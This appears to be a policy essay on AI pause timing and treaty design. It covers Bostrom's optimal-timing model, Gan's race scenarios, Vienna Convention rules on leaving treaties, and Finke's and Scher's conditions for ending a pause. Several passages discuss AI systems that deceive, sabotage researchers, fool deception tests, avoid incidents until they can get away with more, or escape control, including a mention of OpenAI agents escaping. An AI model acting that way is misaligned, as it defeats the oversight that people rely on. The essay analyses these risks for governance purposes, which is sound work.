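So far, the only loss from delay has been some services to customers. Bostrom once argued that an enormous delay could be worthwhile for the sake of future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he instead asks what would be best for people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

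He supposes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping their risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were between launching it now and never launching it, launching would increase average life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97 per cent. This threshold is so high mostly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

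People can also wait for a safer launch. Bostrom starts by assuming that about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting, so another year is worthwhile for them if it raises the chance of a successful launch by more than about 2.5 per cent of its current level. It is well worth waiting a year to raise that chance from 50 to 55 per cent, but not to raise it from 95 to 96 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't use Gan's figures, but combining the two gives a rough idea of how a breakthrough changes the best delay. Without a breakthrough, the best delay is four years. It falls to three if a breakthrough halves the hazard, and to two if the breakthrough also doubles the speed of research. It rises to five if the breakthrough halves the hazard but research then goes at half speed. The breakthrough that also speeds up research makes the next year of delay most valuable, but it justifies the shortest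 delay because researchers finish sooner.

Across many assumptions, Bostrom finds that both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. Waiting soon becomes unnecessary if progress is very fast, and reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile if it is very slow. The longest delays are best when progress is fairly slow but still worth waiting for. When the initial risk is low, he usually favours launching as soon as possible. Otherwise the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk is very high and progress is slow.

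The best launch date also depends on other assumptions. People who value years of life in the distant future much less than years soon to come should wait longer, as should people who dislike risking the life they already have. If life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, people should wait less. The old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and healthy do.

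Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, developers should quickly build a system capable enough to launch and then pause for a few months or years, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases he would even speed up development before the pause. He expects safety research to be moderately productive until such a system exists, then very productive for a few weeks or months, because researchers could study the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would remain fast for perhaps another year and then slow down.

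Pausing early came out better in Gan's figures, even if research went three times as fast during a later pause. Gan and Bostrom disagree mainly about whether a very capable system is dangerous before its official launch. Gan adds risk for every month such a system exists, while Bostrom places most of the risk from AI at the launch. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July is a reason to side with Gan, at least for systems that nobody understands well.

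Solving deception would make Bostrom's plan more attractive, because researchers could use the system without fear of sabotage and would learn more from studying it. A pause at high capability would then be safer and more productive than an earlier one. If researchers wrongly believed they had solved deception, they would spend the pause trusting the advice of a dangerous system.

The plan also needs somebody who can stop development at the right moment and is willing to act on what researchers find. In one version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests that are good at identifying terrible systems but can't reliably tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. They still help, because developers can launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, which a date fixed in advance doesn't allow. But the tests have no value if officials will launch on schedule whatever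 the result.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom argues for accelerating AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. That is a fair description of much of the paper, though Bostrom also recommends a pause just before the launch, when rivals would find it hardest to wait. In a forum version of the paper, Bostrom warns that he has left out other important factors, including the effect on people who don't yet exist.

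Even for someone who cares only about people alive today, how long to delay depends partly on whether those people need superintelligence to live longer. Bostrom accepts that treatments for ageing from weaker AI, or from ordinary medicine, could justify a much longer wait. Suppose people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would then do them less harm than waiting ten years would at present. If weaker AI could cure most major diseases as soon as Amodei expects, people would have a reason to wait longer for the most dangerous systems.

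### Reasons for delay that a solution would leave

If researchers solved alignment, so that models did what their developers intended and hid nothing, people would still have several reasons to want a delay. A pause in training wouldn't be the best response to every one of them.

Developers intend their models to refuse to help with attacks, so solving alignment would probably reduce misuse. Some misuse would remain because some harmful requests look innocent. For example, requests to fix programs led to the export controls on Fable in June. For cyberattacks, companies can give defenders a new model some months before releasing it to everyone else, without halting training. Bostrom points out that more advanced AI might help reduce the dangers of existing models, so a pause would also leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. Biological weapons are a stronger reason to stop at a given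 capability level, because developing and distributing vaccines can take much longer than repairing software. Even then, anyone proposing a pause should say which defences they are waiting for.

The risk of theft is one of the better reasons for a short pause. A thief who copies a model's weights can retrain it to serve new aims, however well its original developer aligned it. If the developer's security is poor, training a stronger model mainly gives thieves a more powerful model to steal. A pause to improve security also has a fairly clear purpose and end, as Anthropic's November delay did. But waiting for protection against the best state hackers could turn a short pause into a very long one.

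Better security also makes delay more useful. In Gan's scenario, a leading country that pauses for as long as it can without losing its lead faces a 29 per cent chance of a global catastrophe. If its rival learned from it only half as fast, that chance would fall to 18 per cent, mostly because the leader could pause for longer.

Solving alignment could make concentrated power a bigger problem, because a would-be dictator could safely rely on a perfectly obedient AI but not on one that might turn against him. A pause would give people time to decide who should control the most powerful systems before they arrive, but the same companies and governments would still be in front when it ended. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security could move AI into military projects, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk of a coup. Laws that require several independent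 people to approve dangerous uses, and models that refuse illegal orders, address concentrated power more directly. A pause is worth having if legislators will use it to pass such laws, but it could be harmful if it leaves a small group in charge of the only exemption.

Halting training is a poor remedy for job losses. Employers could keep replacing people with existing models, and might do so faster once they trusted those models. If a new model would make a country $100 billion richer but cost some of its workers $30 billion, the government could tax the gains, repay the workers and still have $70 billion left. Stopping the model would lose that $70 billion. But governments often don't repay the losers, and those in countries without AI companies might have nobody to tax. People also value their work for reasons other than money. These are good reasons to introduce AI more slowly, so that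 workers can retrain and governments can set up support, but they apply more to how fast employers adopt AI than to whether researchers train it.

The danger from developers who don't adopt the solution is closest to the original reason for a pause. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new method reduces this to 1 per cent. If nobody uses the method, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 67 per cent. If everyone uses it, the chance is 5 per cent. If four use it and one doesn't, the chance is 23 per cent, and nearly all of that comes from the developer that doesn't use it.

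In that situation, further safety research by the four careful developers achieves very little. They would do better to give the method away and help the fifth developer use it, and a government could make its use compulsory. If the fifth developer needs a few months to adopt the method, a pause would be very valuable if that developer took part, but could make matters worse if it kept working and took the lead.

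In Gan's scenario, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and keeps racing. Capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the chance that the leader, considered alone, causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. But it raises the chance that either country causes one from 80 to 97 per cent, because the leader slows down most near the end, when the follower can catch up by building a system that is very capable but less safe.

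Some people would conclude that careful developers should hurry so that their aligned superintelligence can protect everyone from the others. In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on whether it could do so. After a two-year pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other, and 79 per cent if it can't and the follower continues with its weaker safety methods.

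## What follows if the judgement comes before the pause begins

If decision makers judge deception solved before a pause begins, they can prevent the pause by declining to sign an agreement, failing to ratify it, or never giving the order to start. All of these are easier than lifting limits already in force, because nobody has yet set up the inspections and voting rules that would slow the decision down.

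The judgement could be right about all models, including much stronger ones not yet built, right only about current models, or wrong even about those. Officials probably won't know which is true when they decide, so they have to weigh the downsides of each choice in all three cases.

| How good the solution is | What cancelling the pause would cost | What going ahead would cost |
|---|---|---|
| It works on every model | Less time to deal with misuse, job losses and concentrated power | Later medical and economic benefits, and the expense of inspections, for much less added safety |
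| It works only on current models | Developers build models that the solution doesn't cover while still trusting it | A delay to some models that would have been safe |
| It doesn't work | Developers give deceptive models more power, perhaps irreversibly | The costs of delay, and the same danger afterwards unless somebody finds the mistake |

Cancelling the pause can be the worse choice even if the solution probably works on every model. Suppose an unnecessary pause does 10 units of harm and skipping a necessary one does 60. Pausing is then the better choice if there is more than a one in seven chance that the pause is necessary. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would pause only if that chance were above one in two. People could therefore agree about a laboratory's results and still disagree about the pause.

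A pause protects people from a mistaken judgement only if somebody discovers the mistake. Once officials call a problem solved, researchers may move to other work and funders may stop paying for it. The pause could then end on schedule with everyone still trusting a method that doesn't work. A government that pauses despite a claimed solution should therefore pay people to keep trying to break that solution.

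### Before anyone signs

Until a joint pause is signed, either Washington or Beijing can cancel it by leaving the talks, without needing a legal reason. Either can also delay it by asking for more evidence. Negotiators can narrow it by raising the compute limit, shortening the term or exempting models that pass a test.

The American and Chinese governments may not reach the same judgement. If an American laboratory announced that it had solved deception, Chinese officials might suspect that the claim was an excuse for keeping America's lead. They couldn't check it without details of the method, and perhaps access to the models, which the laboratory would want to keep secret. An American government that wanted to replace the pause with compulsory testing would therefore have to share the test.

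If the solution to deception works on every model, ending the talks loses fairly little, and the governments could keep the parts that help with other dangers. The staged route in Scher and colleagues includes secure lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs, which would both be useful even if every model were honest.

If the solution to deception works only on current models, negotiators could limit training compute to the most used for any model on which researchers had tested it. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would be easy to state but would soon stop matching the evidence. If training became three times as efficient each year, after two years a model at the limit would be about as capable as one trained with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the limit was set. Researchers would have to test the solution again each year, or governments would have to keep lowering the limit.

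If the solution doesn't work, cancelling the pause before it begins is especially damaging because it leaves nothing to fall back on. Governments would have to start negotiating again after discovering the mistake. Scher and colleagues note that the START nuclear treaty of 1991 took nine years of intermittent talks. An AI emergency might make governments hurry, but by then there would be more chips to find, and perhaps secret data centres.

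### Between signing and taking effect

Governments normally have to ratify a treaty after signing it. In the United States, this takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of 100 can block a treaty. A treaty to pause AI development could therefore fail if only about a third of the Senate were persuaded that deception had been solved. Governments can also delay a treaty indefinitely without rejecting it. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has still not taken effect because several countries that must ratify it have not done so.

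The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the general rules for this interval. The United States has never ratified the convention but recognises its rules as binding, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 18, a country that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it won't join. A country that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty takes effect, unless that takes unduly long.

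A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it can therefore free itself from its obligations by announcing that it won't join. The United States did this in 2002, when it told the United Nations that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose founding treaty it had signed in 2000. A president who believed deception was solved could quickly do the same with an AI treaty that the United States had signed but not ratified.

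It is less clear what a country may do if it stays a signatory. Lawyers have argued about Article 18 for decades, and an article cited in *Legal Character of Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law* (2019) is subtitled "Making Sense of an Enigma". Kritsiotis, in *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*, counts seven uses of "object and purpose" in the convention, which never defines the phrase.

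Article 18 doesn't require countries to obey a treaty early. A training run slightly above the future limit would probably not defeat the purpose of a treaty that let people keep using existing models, but hiding thousands of chips from future inspectors probably would. The first article of the Scher draft commits countries not to develop superintelligence, whether or not it is deceptive. A government would therefore have a weak argument if it claimed that the danger had gone and further training couldn't defeat the treaty's purpose.

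A government could also try to narrow the treaty by ratifying it with a reservation, for example one that exempted models that passed a deception test. But the convention forbids reservations that conflict with a treaty's object and purpose. If only a few countries negotiated the treaty and each joined on condition that the others accepted all of it, every party would have to agree to the reservation, so the Senate could not exempt American models without China's consent.

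The interval before the pause gives companies a reason to hurry. In the Scher draft, the day the agreement takes effect separates old models from new ones. People could keep using old models, so a laboratory that finished an enormous training run the day before could keep using the result. This rush probably does little harm if the solution to deception works on every model, but if it works only on current ones, the rush could produce models it doesn't cover, and the treaty would then protect people's right to use them.

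Negotiators could remove most of this incentive by counting a model as old only if its developer had finished training it before the treaty opened for signature. They could also apply the limits provisionally from the day of signature, as Article 25 of the convention allows. A country can normally end provisional application by giving notice that it won't join, but the treaty could make that harder.

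A government that had already ratified might try Article 62, which deals with a fundamental change of circumstances. It allows a country to leave only if all of these are true:

- the parties did not foresee the change
- the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent
- the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform

A solution to deception would probably fail this test. Countries that agree to stop until AI is safe can hardly claim they didn't foresee that someone might make it safer. They would probably have had other reasons for joining too, and refraining from large training runs would be the same obligation after the discovery as before.

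Hungary made a similar argument when it wanted to abandon a treaty about building dams on the Danube, partly because of advances in environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, holding that such advances were not completely unforeseen and noting that the treaty already allowed for adjustments. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that Article 62 is more likely to apply if a country outside an AI agreement gains a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

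### When a law or company policy waits for a trigger

Under the capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose, a regulator could keep the pause from starting by accepting a deception test as an adequate safeguard. No pause would have to be cancelled and no vote would take place, so the public might never notice.

Legislators could also weaken the law before anything triggered it. *Free to Build* (Aicentral, 2026) describes several changes of this kind. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before its main requirements took effect. That month the White House reportedly shelved a draft order with a 90-day review of new models, after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order President Trump signed in June asks companies to give the government up to 30 days for review, and they may refuse. A bipartisan draft in Congress would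 stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

These changes did not require anyone to claim that a safety problem was solved. A claim that deception was solved would give politicians a more respectable reason to make similar changes. A company policy is even easier to change, as Anthropic showed when it dropped its pledge to pause.

If the solution works on every model, never triggering the pause is the right result. If it works only on current models, the regulator should ask for new results from the model that reaches the threshold, because that model will be stronger than the ones researchers tested the solution on.

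If the solution to deception doesn't work, a domestic regulator with the power to halt training could use it the day after discovering the mistake, while reviving an abandoned treaty would take years of negotiations. The regulator could not stop developers abroad or recover stolen copies of a model, but its speed is a good reason for legislators to keep the power in law even after a model passes the test.

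### Finke's conditions for ending a pause

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None sets out when its purpose would be fulfilled and it could end. Most of their rules on ending deal with countries that want to leave before then. For example, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying the treaty hindered its defence against terrorists and rogue states.

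Many people who want an AI pause hope to build advanced AI eventually, whereas nobody who signs a ban on biological weapons hopes to build them safely one day. Negotiators of an AI pause will therefore have to write terms for ending it, and earlier treaties offer little guidance on how to do that.

Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria:

- **Accuracy:** whether the condition shows that people have dealt with the danger, even if companies try to meet it without doing so.
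- **Verifiability:** whether all parties can tell when somebody has met it.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether a country has a plausible way out if it changes its mind.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He puts accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives his grades for five conditions. Expert consensus has no separate grade, because he treats it as one kind of progress in preparedness.

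| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |

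Expert consensus deserves its high grade for accuracy only if the experts are right. Governments could ask a council of experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the limits. But a government that worried more about unemployment than the council did might not accept the answer. Governments could instead ask the council to judge solutions to a list of specific problems. Deception could be on that list, but solving it wouldn't show that the list was complete.

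A narrow test can also look stronger than it is. Finke cites one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. This was a test of misuse, but governments should expect similar surprises from tests for deception. A treaty could require a long public challenge before anyone loosens its limits.

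The "medium" grade for the accuracy of an incident-free record seems too generous when the concern is deception. A scheming model would avoid causing incidents until it could get away with more, so a year without incidents would be weak evidence of honesty. Finke also mentions a database that lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious people, so a count like that mostly measures misuse. Someone who wanted the pause to continue could also cause an incident on purpose.

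A fixed term has a clear end, but reaching that date doesn't show that lifting the limits is safe. Companies that expected the limits to end could spend the final year preparing to train much larger models, and everyone with an interest in the decision would know when to lobby.

Finke recommends combining some of these conditions. An agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, catastrophic social change and AI that escapes human control. If governments couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it.

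A country could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. Finke chose that period because developers have built a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to build one. In a collection of 86 international agreements, about 72 per cent had longer notice periods.

Finke bases his plan to postpone the conditions for lifting a pause on the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments agreed to study ozone depletion, and two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. For AI, Finke would impose the limits immediately and leave the conditions until later. This is sensible if nobody can yet write good conditions, but countries would sign without knowing what would end the pause.

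### How the Scher draft would end

Scher and colleagues also leave the conditions open. They suggest requiring a record of successful alignment research, a consensus on methods, a monitored global project, and strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI. But the draft's articles on duration and revision don't include these conditions. The United States and China would decide at the time what was enough.

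| | Finke's recommendation | Scher draft |
|---|---|---|
| If the governments can't agree | The agreement ends after five years | The agreement continues |
| Notice needed to leave | 4 months | 12 months |
| Reason needed to leave | Extraordinary events | Extraordinary events that threaten the country's supreme interests |
| What happens to a leaving country's chips | No rule | The country gives up or disables its large clusters |

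Finke's plan protects against prolonging a pause unnecessarily, while the Scher draft protects against ending one too early. Suppose the American government wrongly believes that deception is solved and the Chinese government disagrees. Under Finke's plan, the United States could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to end. Under the Scher draft, China could veto any loosening. But if the United States were right, China could use its veto to prolong an unnecessary pause. Neither draft would help much if both governments made the same mistake.

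The Scher draft would require a country that leaves to surrender its most powerful chips. A superpower that was certain deception was solved would be reluctant to do so and might break the agreement instead, and few countries could force it to comply. Under Finke's plan, a country that left would keep its chips and could resume large training runs after four months. This makes the plan easier to sign but less useful against a government that decides too soon that deception is solved.

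### Guarding against a premature judgement

Companies that want to resume development and officials who have promised a quick restart should not decide whether deception is solved. A treaty could have each government appoint half of a panel and require a majority of each half for approval. But assessors whose jobs end with the pause may be too slow to approve anything, so governments should give them fixed terms and pay them the same whatever they decide.

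The institutions needed to make this judgement hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI proposal for regulation described in detail how federal law would override state law, but left the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors mostly undefined. A government that enacted the override first could remove state limits years before it had anyone to judge what should replace them.

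Negotiators should also write the criteria before they know who would pass. Finke's plan might not allow this, because the new organisation could still be writing its criteria in the fifth year. If a laboratory had announced a solution by then, governments would know which wording favoured it. To avoid this, they could require a first version by the end of the second year and apply any changes only to claims made after them. The criteria would be cruder, but harder to tailor to one company's method.

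Raising a compute limit in steps would give people a chance to check the solution on slightly stronger models. A thousandfold increase would take three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones, so testing for a year after each step would take three years or seven. If training also became three times as efficient each year, each tenfold step would increase effective compute about thirtyfold.

Proceeding in steps is most useful if the solution works only on current models, because researchers could see its results getting worse before it failed completely. It is less useful if the solution never worked, since a model that can fool the test at one step may also fool it at the next. Assessors should therefore use new tests, designed by different people, at every step.

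Governments also need a way to restore limits, and the Scher draft provides a rather weak one. The head of its technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it. If they had loosened the limits together and only one later saw the mistake, the other could block a lasting correction.

Making every increase temporary would be safer. A higher limit could expire after a year unless the assessors renewed it, so disagreement among them would restore the old limit. But companies would be reluctant to pay for a data centre they might have to stop using, and a government that was behind could try to hold back its rival by pressing its appointees to refuse renewal. Governments could make this pressure less effective by making appointees hard to remove and requiring them to publish their reasons.

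Restoring a limit on training would not remove models already trained under the higher limit. The agreement would also have to let officials restrict the use of those models, and inspectors would have to keep tracking chips after the limits rose. Otherwise, people who discovered the mistake might only be able to prevent the next model.

### When strict criteria outlast the danger

All these safeguards make it harder to end a pause for a bad reason, but also for a good one. Finke warns that someone may spend money to keep an agreement in place after safe development becomes possible. For example, a developer that is behind might benefit from the delay.

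The downside of strict rules depends partly on whether people can try again. Suppose that each year assessors run a test that a real solution passes 80 per cent of the time and a false one passes 20 per cent of the time. Strict rules require a solution to pass three independent tests in the same year, while lax rules require one.

| | One test | Three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait if the solution is real | 1.25 years | 1.95 years |
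| Chance of approving a false solution within five years | 67% | 4% |

In this example, strict rules delay a real solution by about eight months on average and prevent most mistaken approvals. That would be worthwhile, but it depends on a real solution having an independent chance of passing each year's tests. If the criteria were badly designed, a real solution might fail every year for the same reason, and the pause would continue until somebody changed the rules.

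The objection is strongest when the criteria may be impossible to meet. One of Finke's examples is a mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements, which he says many AI developers treat as unachievable. A treaty that required such a proof might amount to a permanent ban, even if its supporters called it a pause. People who want a permanent ban should say so, as Casar and Sanders do in their bill, because others may support a pause only if it can end.

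Governments could also attach different limits to different dangers. If researchers solved deception but not the theft of models, a government could allow more training at companies with good security and keep the limits on others. It would have to justify each remaining limit by a danger that still existed. This would be more complicated than a single pause, but the government could lift each limit when it was no longer needed, without waiting for solutions to the other dangers.

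The assessors could have a duty to explain every refusal by naming the missing evidence and describing an experiment that could supply it. If they couldn't do so within a fixed time, the limit would rise by one step. This rule would be risky if the assessors had a well-founded suspicion that they didn't yet know how to test, which could easily happen with a deceptive model. They should therefore be able to ask for more time, but both governments should have to approve a second extension.
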